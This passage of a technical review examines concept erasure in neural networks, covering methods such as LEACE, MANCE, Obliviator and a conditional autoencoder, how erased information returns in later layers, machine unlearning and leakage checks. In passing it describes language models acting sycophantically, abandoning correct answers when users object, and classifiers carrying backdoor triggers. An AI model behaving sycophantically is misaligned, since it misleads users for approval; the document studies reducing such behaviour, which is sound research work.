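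As also predicted, TC-LEACE did not noticeably increase conditional leakage in any of the four models. It improved task performance mainly in the third of pairs with the strongest associations, where it removed about two thirds of the loss. It made almost no difference in the middle third. In the weakest third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes an extra direction when there is hardly any association to preserve.

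## Does leftover information matter if linear probes cannot find it?

Leftover information that linear probes cannot find matters most when nonlinear computation follows the erasure. If the edited representation feeds only into a linear layer, that layer's average output is the same for every group, which limits how much the leftover information can affect it. But most layers of a neural network feed into nonlinear ones. In two 2026 experiments, an erased feature became linearly readable again within one or two layers.

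### The argument that linear erasure is enough

*LEACE* argues that a model can use a feature only if its output carries information about that feature. The model computes its output from the representation, so if no probe of a given type can predict the feature from that representation, no model of that type can use the feature. The paper adds that networks seem to encode features along linear directions, so nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary.

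The paper acknowledges that the first argument works only if the probes are at least as flexible as the part of the network that follows the edit. Linear probes are flexible enough when only a single linear layer follows, but not when the edit is in the middle of a network. In that case, the justification for linear erasure is the second argument, that later layers may not use the remaining information because they learned to extract the feature along a direction that has been removed.

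Results with linear output layers are mostly favourable. *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and used a linear classifier to predict each person's profession. It measured bias as the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. However, refitting the classifier to the edited representations raised the gap to 0.158. LEACE equalises the average representations of men and women overall, but not necessarily within each profession, where the gap is measured.

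Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested a more extreme case by training a linear classifier to detect collapsed lungs from a frozen model's representations of 1,152 chest X-rays. Half the images showed both a collapsed lung and a chest tube, and half showed neither, so the classifier could succeed by detecting the tube. On test patients with every combination of the two, its accuracy in the worst-performing group was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. Linearly erasing the tube information closed most of this gap. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

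Erasure can also fail with a linear output layer. *InstantForget* (2026) studied classifiers with a backdoor, which makes them assign any input containing a trigger pattern to one target class. LEACE removed the linear difference between triggered and clean inputs just before the output layer, but the classifiers still assigned triggered inputs to the target class. According to the paper, this happened because the erased direction represented the target class as much as the trigger.

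### How a later layer can make the remainder linear

Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It can turn a difference in correlation into a difference in averages. Take the earlier example of two features that have a correlation of +0.8 on scanner A and −0.8 on scanner B. All the means are zero, so LEACE changes nothing. Suppose the next layer calculates

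ReLU(x₁ + x₂), ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Adding the first two and subtracting the last two gives |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|, which is positive when the features have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. For example, feature values of 2 and 1 give 3 − 1 = 2, while 2 and −1 give 1 − 3 = −2. A linear probe on this layer can therefore identify the scanner about 80% of the time, as accurately as the best possible nonlinear probe on the original features.

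Fel and colleagues found signs of this process in the image model DINOv2. They trained it to distinguish land birds from waterbirds using 2,066 pictures in which every land bird had a land background and every waterbird a water background. In one version, they used LEACE to erase the background at layer 9. A new linear probe at that layer then detected the background with an AUC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Linear probes could detect the background again within two layers. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the covariances, which still differed between land and water backgrounds after LEACE equalised the means.

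The nonlinear probe confirms that information about the background was still present at layer 9. It does not prove that the later layers recovered the background from the covariances, because attention, which moves information between parts of an image, could also have contributed. The model also kept training with the eraser in place, so it could adapt, and a model with fixed weights might restore less of the background information.

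### An erased property that returned in an astronomy model

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) tested AION-1 with its weights fixed. The model represents each galaxy at 585 positions, 576 for image patches and nine for measurements of brightness and dust. Its encoder has 12 blocks, each starting with an attention step in which every position takes a weighted average of information from the others. The researchers used the encoder's output to predict redshift, which indicates how far away a galaxy is.

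They used LEACE to erase spatial extent, a measure of how much of a galaxy's light falls outside a small central circle, from the output of the first block. As a control, they fitted a second eraser after shuffling the spatial extent values among galaxies. The table shows the share of variance (R²) that linear probes could explain in new galaxies:

| Property and stage | Unedited | Erased | Shuffled control |
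|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial extent, at the erasure | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.902 |
| Spatial extent, after the next attention step | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.912 |
| Spatial extent, end of encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.932 |
| Redshift, at the erasure | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| Redshift, end of encoder | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

A single attention step made spatial extent almost as readable as it had been without erasure. The recovery was also incomplete on redshift, where the final loss was 0.054, compared with 0.011 for the control.

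Zhang and colleagues do not establish how the property returned. The attention step may have used nonlinear information or linear information at individual positions. They fitted the eraser to the average over all 585 positions and then applied it at each one, so LEACE's guarantee covers only the average.

For example, let s be a galaxy's spatial extent, and suppose that after erasure a feature equals s at one position and −s at another. Their average is always zero, so a linear probe on the average cannot recover s. But if attention weights the first position by 0.75 and the second by 0.25, the result is 0.75s − 0.25s = 0.5s, and a linear probe can recover s again.

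Fitting a separate eraser at each position would help distinguish the two explanations. If the features at every position had zero covariance with spatial extent, any fixed weighted sum of them would too. Spatial extent could then become linearly recoverable again only through a nonlinear step, such as attention weights that vary from galaxy to galaxy.

### Information that a probe can recover but the model does not use

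A probe can show that information is recoverable from a representation, but not that the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues found an example in AION-1's first block, which has 12 attention heads, units that each compute their own weighted average. Head 1 gave the best linear prediction of spatial extent, with an R² of 0.767, but replacing its output with zeros changed the R² for redshift by less than 0.002, even when measured separately for compact and extended galaxies. Head 3 gave the worst prediction of spatial extent, yet removing it lowered the R² for redshift from 0.931 to 0.879.

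The model appears to use spatial extent, even though removing Head 1 had little effect. When the researchers replaced each galaxy's image with a compact spot of the same brightness, the R² fell to 0.556, below the 0.869 of a predictor that used no images. The drop was largest for the most extended galaxies. Several heads carry the same information, and a probe of the other 11 could still predict spatial extent with an R² of 0.771.

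Rescaling a feature can also change what a model uses without changing what a probe can recover. Suppose an edit divides a feature by ten. A newly trained probe can multiply its weight by ten and lose nothing, but the model's next layer has fixed weights and receives a tenth of the original signal. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) makes this point about language models, comparing LEACE with a filter that shrinks directions without deleting them. LEACE made the target feature harder for new linear probes to predict. The study generated no text after the erasure, so this result does not show whether the model's behaviour changed.

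Fel and colleagues showed that a language model's behaviour can change while a safety-relevant feature remains readable. They measured sycophancy by how often a model abandoned its answer to a factual question when the user objected. Training OLMo 3 on pairs of preferred and rejected replies normally makes it more sycophantic, so they added a penalty when the model's preference between two replies depended on a direction that represented sycophancy. The model kept nearly all the benefits of the training on other benchmarks, and its sycophancy stayed close to its level before this training. A new linear probe could still identify sycophantic replies perfectly, so preventing the increase did not require erasing sycophancy from the representation.

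A feature that linear probes cannot recover can still influence a model. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) notes that the effects of a visual cue may be nonlinear, spread across other units, or already part of later calculations. For example, an image classifier might count a watery background as evidence for a waterbird before an eraser removes information about the background. That evidence could still affect the decision even though linear probes can no longer detect the background.

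### Testing use with a matched random edit

Researchers can erase a feature to find out whether a model uses it. Since almost any edit makes a model somewhat worse, they repeat the test with random edits of the same size. If erasing the feature hurts performance much more than the random edits do, the model probably uses the feature or something closely related to it.

The size of an edit can mean the number of dimensions it removes or the amount by which it changes the representation, and these can differ greatly. Suppose the eraser removes one direction from a 768-dimensional representation, and that direction contains 5% of the variance. A random direction contains only about 0.13% on average, so a random edit would have to remove about 38 directions to delete as much variance.

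*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment from BERT, one layer at a time, and compared this with random erasure matched for the amount of change. At layer 11, erasing negation shrank the distances between matched pairs of sentences by 9.9%, while random erasure shrank them by 0.1%. This shows that the erased direction helped to separate the sentences, but not that BERT relied on it. The study therefore also tested BERT's behaviour on five tasks, where 8 of 11 checks indicated that the erasure had specifically affected the intended concept.

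Even a well-matched control cannot show that the erased direction represented only one feature. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built small networks that compress 16 inputs into four numbers and then reconstruct the inputs from those numbers. Some of these networks represented inputs A and B as opposite directions along the same axis. Erasing B with LEACE more than doubled the average squared error in reconstructing A, from 0.020 to 0.044. A researcher who looked only at the overall damage might attribute all of it to the loss of B.

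### Erasing part of speech from every layer

*LEACE* tested whether language models use a word's part of speech. The researchers erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. Erasing it before layer 8 had little effect on BERT's predictions, and erasing it at layer 11 had the most, although earlier research had found that probes could read part of speech best in earlier layers. BERT may not use the information until later layers, or those layers may have rebuilt it after an early erasure, as AION-1's later layers did with spatial extent.

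Erasing the feature at every layer, which the paper calls concept scrubbing, removes this ambiguity, at least for linear information. The method fits an eraser to the first layer's input, applies it, and runs that layer on the edited data. It then fits a new eraser to the second layer's input, and so on. Erasers fitted to an unedited model might miss part of the feature, because each edit changes the inputs to all later layers.

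The researchers applied concept scrubbing to seven language models, using about 4.2 million tokens (words or word fragments) to fit the erasers and the same number to test them. The control removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions at every layer. The table shows the models' prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column gives the error of a method that ignores context and predicts tokens only from how common they are:

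| Model | Unedited | Random erasure | Part of speech erased | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

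The paper presents these results as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linear information about part of speech. Erasing that information did far more damage than erasing random directions, but the control matched only the number of dimensions erased. Random directions in a large model usually contain very little of the variance, so some of the extra damage may come from making a larger change to the representations.

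Two other details suggest that the figures overstate the importance of part of speech. Three of the four Pythia models ended up worse than the method that ignores context. Losing part of speech alone should not make a model that bad, so the edits probably pushed the models into unfamiliar states where they predicted badly. The researchers also tried an older eraser, SAL, which does not account for correlations between features. SAL raised LLaMA 7B's error to 3.24, compared with 1.73 for the newer eraser, although both erased the same concept. The damage therefore depends on the eraser as well as on the model's use of the feature.

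Concept scrubbing also leaves nonlinear information in place. Each layer could still use that information in its calculations before the next eraser removed any linear trace of the result.

### When the output forgets a class but a probe recovers it

The opposite problem arises in machine unlearning, where the goal is to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The model's output may no longer show any knowledge of the data, even though a linear probe can still find information about it in the representation.

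Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, used seven unlearning methods to make a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs forget airplanes, one of its ten classes. They then froze everything except the output layer and trained a new linear layer on all ten classes. For comparison, they trained networks without airplane photographs.

To see how easily each network could relearn the class, they trained it further on just five airplane photographs until it recognised at least 90% of airplanes in the test set. An epoch is one pass through the training data:

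| Network | Output accuracy on airplanes | Probe accuracy on airplanes | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 98.20% | Not applicable |
| Trained without airplanes | 0% | 45.14% | 44–48 in 7 of 10 networks |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.02% | 4–5 |
| SSD | 0% | 70.24% | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 70.24% | 15–16 in 2 of 3 runs |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.68% | Not reached in 3 runs |

After unlearning with SSD, the network never classified an airplane correctly, but the probe identified 70% of them. For a network trained without airplanes, the probe identified 45%. This is a fairer baseline than the 10% expected from random guessing, because features learned from birds, ships and other classes also help to distinguish airplanes. Only the difference of about 25 percentage points is evidence that SSD left information about airplanes in the network.

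Probe accuracy was a poor guide to how easily a network could relearn the airplane class. The Amnesiac network had a higher probe accuracy than SSD but never relearned the class to 90% accuracy. SCRUB had almost the same probe accuracy as a network trained without airplanes but relearned them about ten times as fast. However, SCRUB lost all its accuracy on the other nine classes as it relearned, so its speed may reflect a tendency to label everything an airplane. SSD and POUR-D give better evidence of useful leftover information, because they relearned faster than the networks trained without airplanes and were more accurate on the other classes.

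Samanta and colleagues built small networks in which the output could stop revealing an input without the representation losing any information about it. They trained only the output layer to stop reporting input B. The AUC for detecting B from the output fell to 0.505 because a final ReLU turned nearly all the scores into zeros. Restoring one number, the constant added to B's score, raised the AUC to 0.815. The information had to survive in this experiment because the layer that produces the representation was fixed. When the researchers also trained that layer, at the same rate, restoring the constant no longer helped. The AUC of a linear probe of the representation fell from 0.867 to 0.511, although more flexible probes still found some traces of B.

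### Which uses need more than a linear guarantee

Ensuring that linear probes cannot find the information can be enough when a developer controls everything that uses the representation. For example, a company might score job applications with one linear layer on top of a frozen language model. Erasing gender from the representation would make the average score the same for men and women, at least in the data used to fit the eraser. If the company also wants equal averages among equally qualified applicants, it needs an eraser that works within each level of qualification. If it uses the scores to make decisions, equal averages do not ensure equal acceptance rates, so it should check the decisions too.

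Linear erasure is also useful for showing that a model relies on a feature. If erasing the feature has a large effect compared with a well-matched control, that is evidence of this reliance even if the eraser left nonlinear traces. A small effect is weaker evidence that the model does not use the feature, because later layers may have rebuilt it or another part of the model may carry the same information.

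A deep network may still use a feature that linear probes cannot find at one layer. A developer who wants to prevent this can check whether linear probes can find the feature again at later layers, but also needs to test the model's behaviour. A direct test is to change only that feature in the input, such as by showing the same bird on land and on water, and see whether the output changes.

The guarantee can also stop holding if training continues. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) warns that an encoder, in this case one that prepares data for transmission, can move private information into directions that a fixed eraser does not remove. The paper's method therefore refits the erasers every five epochs, which keeps the linear protection up to date but does not extend it to nonlinear information.

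Representations need the strongest protection when they are released to other people, because the recipients can train any probe on them. After LEACE, neural networks could still detect chest tubes well in the chest X-ray study from the previous section. A hospital that wants to keep such information private needs an eraser that also works against nonlinear probes.

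## Can nonlinear erasure remove what linear erasure leaves?

Nonlinear erasers can remove much of what linear erasers leave. Neural networks given the output of the best nonlinear erasers predict the erased feature only slightly more accurately than a rule that always guesses the larger group. But no method guarantees this result for real representations, and stronger erasure usually destroys more of the other information in them.

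Researchers have tested most of these methods on Bias in Bios, the short biographies from earlier sections, where the aim is to erase gender and keep profession. A neural network can predict gender from BERT's unedited representations with 99% accuracy, and profession, out of 28 options, with 80%. Always guessing "male" is right for about 54% of the biographies.

### Matching covariances as well as means

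The simplest step beyond LEACE is to match the groups' covariances as well as their means, as CovBat is designed to do for scanners. Singh and colleagues derived an affine map for steering that gives the cases in one group the mean and covariance of the other. If both groups are multivariate normal, their distributions are then identical and no probe can distinguish them.

Real representations are not normally distributed, so information can remain in higher moments. *MANCE* measured how much a neural network could still recover from 13 language models. The researchers applied LEACE and then deleted the two directions in which the groups' covariances differed most. The table gives the average accuracy on new cases:

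| Erased concept | Guessing the larger group | After LEACE | After LEACE and the covariance step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Safety of a reply | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |

The covariance step removed nearly all of the probe's remaining advantage for sycophancy, about half for safety and about a quarter for gender. Since the step deletes only two directions, some of the advantage that is left may still come from a difference in covariance.

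Simai and colleagues tried Singh and colleagues' map on the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, after toxic and non-toxic prompts. New probes classified the prompts as toxic or non-toxic with 86.8% accuracy before the edit and 71.3% after it, about the same as the 71.4% possible from the prompt's topic alone. Matching only the means raised the accuracy to 99.2%. Adding the same shift to every state could not have had this effect, so the edit probably depended on each prompt's true label and added information about that label to the states.

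### Erasing in a kernel feature space

Another idea is to calculate extra features from the representation, such as squares and products, and apply a linear eraser to the enlarged set. Kernels make this practical. A kernel is a formula that gives the similarity of two cases across a very long list of features without calculating the list. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues used kernels for concept erasure in 2022.

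The protection did not extend to other nonlinear probes. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that the method guards only against linear probes of the enlarged features. In the earlier example, the residuals have a standard deviation of 1 on one scanner and 3 on the other. Suppose the features are the residual x and its square, x². The average of x² differs between the scanners, so a linear eraser replaces x² with a constant. The average of x is the same on both, so the eraser leaves x unchanged. A new probe can then square x and identify the scanner as well as before.

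### Matching whole distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, also use a kernel, but they apply it to the edited representations. Their method, LEOPARD, minimizes a distance between the groups called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within group A + average similarity within group B − 2 × average similarity between the groups.

The similarity of two cases is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ sets the scale. If the groups have the same distribution, a case is as similar to the other group as to its own, and the terms in the MMD cancel. With this kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, so it is sensitive to differences in moments of every order.

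LEOPARD reduces the MMD by choosing which directions to keep and deleting the rest. In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of +0.8 on one scanner and −0.8 on the other, it could keep either feature alone, because each has the same distribution on both scanners. This removes all information about the scanner but loses one of the two features. The example with unequal spreads has only one feature, so LEOPARD would have to delete it, even though rescaling it would have been enough.

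Saillenfest and Lemberger got better results when they applied LEACE first. They compared this version with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier erasers that train a neural network to scatter the cases within each group. These are the accuracies of neural-network probes on Bias in Bios:

| Eraser | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
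| LEOPARD, keeping 150 of 768 directions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 directions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing the largest group | 53.5% | 33.5% |

LEOPARD with 150 directions hid gender slightly better than the older methods and kept much more information about profession. FaRM did better on description length, which reflects how hard it is for a probe to learn gender. On a set of tweets, LEOPARD did worse than both older methods at hiding the author's dialect (the dataset's stand-in for race) and at keeping information about sentiment. The researchers attribute this to the limits of a linear edit.

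### Removing dependence in rounds

Obliviator, the method that Akbari and colleagues propose, trains neural networks to make the representation independent of the erased feature. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which extends covariance to nonlinear functions. In the example of unequal spreads, the residual has zero covariance with the scanner, but its square does not. HSIC adds up the squared covariances between many such functions of the representation and functions of the erased feature. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the two are independent. Its estimate from n cases is

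trace(KHLH) / n²,

where K contains the similarities between the representations, L contains the similarities between the cases' values of the erased feature, and H subtracts averages.

Obliviator alternates between two steps. In the first, it trains an encoder network to lower the HSIC between the network's output and the feature being erased, while keeping the output's HSIC with the original representation high. If the developer has labels for a task, this step also keeps the output's HSIC with those labels high. In the second, it finds functions of the output that covary strongly with the information worth keeping and have zero covariance with the feature being erased. The values of these functions become the input to the next encoder.

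Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on Bias in Bios and two sets of tweets, measuring how well the best of several nonlinear probes could still predict the erased feature. On BERT's representations, after erasure with the best earlier methods, the probe was 8 to 14 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the larger group. Obliviator reduced that gap to about zero.

Obliviator also removed a lot of other information. When Simai and colleagues ran it until probes could predict gender with only about 56% accuracy, accuracy for profession fell from 80% to about 61%, or 56% if Obliviator had no profession labels. This agrees with a test in *MANCE*, where Obliviator did not reduce gender accuracy to chance in any of 13 language models when it was allowed to lower profession accuracy by at most five points.

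### MANCE: following a probe along the data

MANCE changes each representation in small steps that make the concept harder for a probe to predict. The full version starts with LEACE and the covariance step described above, and then runs 60 rounds of the following procedure:

1. Train a neural network to predict the concept from the partly edited representations. Retrain it from scratch every eight rounds, because a new probe may find information that the last one missed.
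2. For each case, find its nearest neighbours among the unedited representations, and calculate the main directions in which those neighbours differ from each other.
3. Calculate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the case would alter the probe's prediction fastest. Keep only the part that lies along the neighbours' directions, and give more weight to directions in which they vary more.
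4. Move the case along the resulting line by at most a tenth of its average distance from the neighbours.

Steps 2 and 3 assume that real representations occupy a thin, curved region of the space, called a manifold. Moving a representation out of this region may damage other information, so MANCE is designed to keep representations inside it. The edit doesn't use the concept labels of new cases.

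The researchers tested MANCE in 119 settings. Thirty-nine paired each of the 13 language models with each of the three concepts in the table above. The other 80 used the image model CLIP's representations of CelebA photographs. Each of 40 facial attributes was the erasure target in two tests, one checking for damage to the five attributes least correlated with the target and the other for damage to the five most correlated. When the target was "male", for example, the most correlated attributes included "wearing lipstick" and "heavy makeup".

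An edit counted only if it lowered the average accuracy for the five other attributes by no more than a set limit. The table shows how many percentage points a probe for the erased attribute still scored above guessing, with the number of attributes that met the limit in brackets:

| Eraser | Unrelated attributes, 3-point limit | Related attributes, 3-point limit | Related attributes, 10-point limit |
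|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 6.4 (40) | 6.2 (37) | 6.4 (40) |
| LEACE and the covariance step | 5.1 (40) | 4.0 (34) | 5.1 (40) |
| Full MANCE | 0.0 (40) | 2.6 (34) | 1.7 (40) |

MANCE left the least information in all three comparisons, but it could not fully hide every attribute without damaging related ones. In the language models, it left an average of 0.0 points within a 3-point limit in 37 of the 39 settings, while LEACE left an average of 18.6 points across all 39.

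These figures probably overstate how well MANCE works. For each method that works in rounds, the researchers reported the round in which the probe's test accuracy was closest to guessing. With only 300 test photographs, accuracy can vary by two or three points by chance, so the best of 60 rounds will tend to look better than it is.

Accuracy also understates how much information remains about rare attributes such as baldness. In He and colleagues' study, neural networks still reached an AUC of 0.86 to 0.90 on CelebA after LEACE, which indicates much more leakage than the 6.4 points of accuracy.

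To test the manifold hypothesis, the researchers also let the edits go in any direction. Within a 3-point limit, this version left 9.8 points in the language models and met the limit in only 30 settings. But it also replaced each case's own limit on how far it could move with one multiplier for all cases, so the manifold may explain only part of the difference.

### An autoencoder that receives the label separately

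Simai and colleagues train an encoder and a decoder together:

1. The encoder turns a representation x, which has 768 numbers for BERT, into a code z with 512 numbers. It does not receive the concept label c.
2. The decoder receives z and the true label c, and tries to reconstruct x.
3. Training adjusts both networks to minimize the average squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, λ × HSIC(z, c). The researchers usually set λ to 5.
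4. After training, the developer uses z as the erased representation and needs no labels for new cases.

The decoder already has the person's gender, so the encoder can leave gender out of the code without increasing the reconstruction error, and doing so lowers the HSIC penalty. Everything else about x has to pass through the code, so the reconstruction error penalizes the encoder for dropping it.

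To check that the result did not depend on one type of probe, the researchers trained three others from scratch on the codes for Bias in Bios. Always guessing "male" would be right 53.7% of the time:

| Probe | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with four layers | 55.6% | 73.3% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 54.3% | 75.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 74.8% |

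For all three, gender accuracy was within about three points of guessing, and profession accuracy fell by only five to seven points. The main probe, a larger neural network, gave similar results. At the same gender accuracy, the autoencoder kept profession accuracy at least 13 points higher than Obliviator did, although the autoencoder used no profession labels. It erased gender less completely from the representations of LLaMA, another language model, where gender accuracy was still about 63% in the comparison the researchers highlight. The researchers reported the best of five training runs for every method.

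A statistical test found that some dependence between the code and the author's dialect remained in both sets of tweets. The researchers ran the test on 20 separate samples from each set. With 1,000 tweets per sample, they detected no dependence. With 5,000, they detected it in 13 samples from the first set and 10 from the second, when chance alone would produce about one detection per set.

### What the autoencoder's guarantee assumes

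Simai and colleagues prove that an ideal version of their method would hide the concept C from every probe and keep as much other information as possible. They assume that C and a second factor U, which contains everything worth keeping, together determine the representation X, and that X determines both C and U. They also assume that U is independent of C, that the code Z is exactly independent of C, and that the decoder reconstructs X perfectly.

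The proof uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. Because Z is calculated from X and is independent of C,

I(X; Z) = I(X; Z | C) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C).

The last term is the uncertainty about X that remains given both the code and the concept. Perfect reconstruction makes it zero. The code then contains H(X | C) bits of information about X, the most that any code independent of C can contain.

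This argument shows what the code keeps, but the protection against probes comes from assuming that Z and C are independent. Training does not ensure independence; it only lowers an estimate of HSIC on the training data, as the researchers acknowledge. They also prove that if reconstruction is nearly perfect and small errors in X cause only small errors in U, then U is nearly recoverable from Z and C together. They give no similar bound on how much a probe could learn about C when HSIC is small but not zero.

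The kept information may also be unusable without the concept, as in the earlier example of two coin flips. Suppose each representation contains only a person's gender and whether they are a nurse or a surgeon, with all four combinations equally common. A code of 1 for female nurses and male surgeons, and 0 for everyone else, meets all the assumptions above, but no probe could predict profession from the code alone. Simai and colleagues' proof about steering excludes such cases by adding an assumption that holds if no two values of U are equally common. On Bias in Bios, the trained encoder avoided this problem, since the probes predicted profession from the code alone.

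### Why correlation forces a trade-off

In many applications, the concept to be erased is correlated with something worth keeping, so no eraser can hide the concept and fully preserve the rest. Akbari and colleagues created such a correlation by choosing tweets so that 80% of the happy ones were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English. If there are as many happy tweets as sad ones, 80% of the African-American English tweets are happy, compared with 20% of the Standard American English tweets.

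As in the earlier example of datasets with different shares of dementia patients, a classifier that uses a representation independent of dialect must have error rates for the two dialect groups that add up to at least the gap in sentiment between the groups, here 60 percentage points. Its accuracy on these tweets therefore cannot exceed 70%, even if sentiment could be predicted perfectly from the original representation.

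Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator's trade-off got worse as they made the sample more skewed. They attribute this to a biased estimate of the dependence. The argument above predicts a worse trade-off even with a perfect estimate, provided the test tweets are equally skewed.

For Bias in Bios, the same argument sets a looser limit. When Saillenfest and Lemberger predicted professions from the unedited representations, the shares of men and women assigned to each profession differed by a total of 57 percentage points across the 28 professions. If the true shares differ about as much, a classifier using a representation independent of gender could reach about 87% accuracy. That is higher than the 80% achieved without erasure, so this limit alone does not explain the losses in the experiments.

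Part of the loss depends on the model that supplies the representations. When Obliviator used profession labels, profession accuracy fell much less on representations from DeepSeek, a larger language model, than on BERT's. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off partly reflects how a model mixes gender and profession, not only how the two are related in the world.

Simai and colleagues simulated data with three factors worth keeping, one of which was correlated with the concept. As they strengthened this correlation, the code gradually lost information about that factor but kept the other two almost perfectly. A probe for the concept stayed near chance throughout.

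### How much information perfect erasure can keep

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* proves that a perfectly erased representation can contain at most H(X | C) bits about the original, the same limit as in the autoencoder proof. For example, suppose group A has two equally common representations, x₁ and x₂, and group B has two others, x₃ and x₄. If the groups are equally large, the original representation contains two bits, one for the group and one for the difference within it. An eraser that maps x₁ and x₃ to one output and x₂ and x₄ to another removes the first bit and keeps the second.

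An eraser that always gives the same output for the same input can reach this limit only if the groups' probabilities match. Suppose instead that x₃ makes up 90% of group B and x₄ only 10%. Each output must be equally common in both groups, and without randomness this requires giving every case the same output. A random eraser can keep more information by sending some of the x₃ cases to one output and some to the other. The paper's method works this way for unequal groups. In simulations, it hid the concept but kept less information than the limit allows.

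These results assume that the set of possible representations is finite and that each representation occurs in only one group. Under those assumptions, H(X | C) equals H(X) − H(C), so erasing a two-group concept need not remove more than one bit of information. But this limit applies only to the total amount of information lost, and the lost information may be needed for the task. In the tweet example, losing less than one bit reduces the best possible accuracy from 100% to 70%.

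Real representations have hundreds of continuous features, so the researchers had to estimate each group's distribution from a sample. The guarantee of perfect erasure depends on how accurate that estimate is.

### Practical costs

The methods also differ in the size of their output and in how long they take to fit. The times below come from different studies, datasets and computers, so they are only a rough guide:

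| Method | Output | Time to fit |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE and the covariance step | Original size, with up to three directions removed | Several seconds |
| LEOPARD | Original size, with most directions removed in the gender tests | Not reported |
| Obliviator | Size can change | About 25 minutes for 15 rounds |
| MANCE | Original size | About 8 minutes |
| Conditional autoencoder | 512 numbers | About 9 minutes |

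*MANCE* reports that Obliviator took only 20 to 24 seconds on a sample of 12,000 biographies. The MANCE method is also slow to apply to new cases, because it has to search the stored representations for each case's neighbours.

An edited representation must keep its original size if it has to go back into the original model, because the next layer expects a fixed number of inputs. The size can change if the developer trains a new classifier on the edited representations or releases them to other researchers. The autoencoder's decoder can restore the original size if it receives the same label for every case, but reconstruction errors can ruin the model's output.

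Simai and colleagues replaced Qwen's internal state with a decoded reconstruction at each step of generating text. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the original model, rose from 3.4 to 2,807. Decoding with the original labels did similar damage, so the reconstruction was the cause, not the change of concept. A code with 2,048 numbers reduced the perplexity to 10.9. For most of their text-generation experiments, they instead kept the original state and added only the difference between its decoded toxic and non-toxic versions, which steers the model without erasing the concept.

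It is not yet clear whether MANCE or the autoencoder does less damage for the same degree of erasure. On the biographies, MANCE reduced accuracy for gender to chance on average and lowered accuracy for profession by 1.4 points, less than the autoencoder did. But MANCE was tested with a small network trained for at most 200 steps on 7,200 biographies. Simai and colleagues trained a deeper network for up to 200 passes through the data, so their probe might find gender information in MANCE's output that the smaller one missed.

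## Which checks reveal what is left?

No single check reveals every kind of leftover or injected information, so an analyst has to run several. A sensible order is to compare the groups' means and covariances, train new probes, repeat both steps among cases that share other known characteristics, and then run a general test of dependence. Every step needs held-out data, split as described earlier, because a correction can look perfect on the data used to fit it.

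### Comparing means, variances and covariances

This check is quick, but it involves many comparisons. With two scanners and 62 brain measurements, there are 62 pairs of means and 1,953 pairs of variances and covariances. Even if the scanners did not differ at all, about 98 of the 1,953 would differ significantly at the 5% level. The analyst can instead sum the squared differences, then shuffle the scanner labels many times to see how large that sum gets by chance.

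For a continuous confound such as age, the analyst can compare the average residual across age bands, but two bands may not be enough. In the earlier curved example, where the residual was a² − 1/3, people under 50 and people over 50 have the same average residual. Three bands reveal the curve because the middle band has a lower average than the outer two.

The comparison also shows which repair might help. For example, rescaling could correct a difference in variance, and extra terms in the regression could capture a curve. But the comparison misses differences in higher moments, such as skew, and can miss differences that are tiny in each feature but add up across many.

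### Training new probes

The next step is to train new probes on the corrected data. A probe trained before the correction can't show that the scanner information is gone. Suppose it predicts the scanner from feature 1, and an edit swaps features 1 and 2. The old probe's accuracy may fall to chance although the edit removed nothing, and a new probe would learn to predict the scanner from feature 2.

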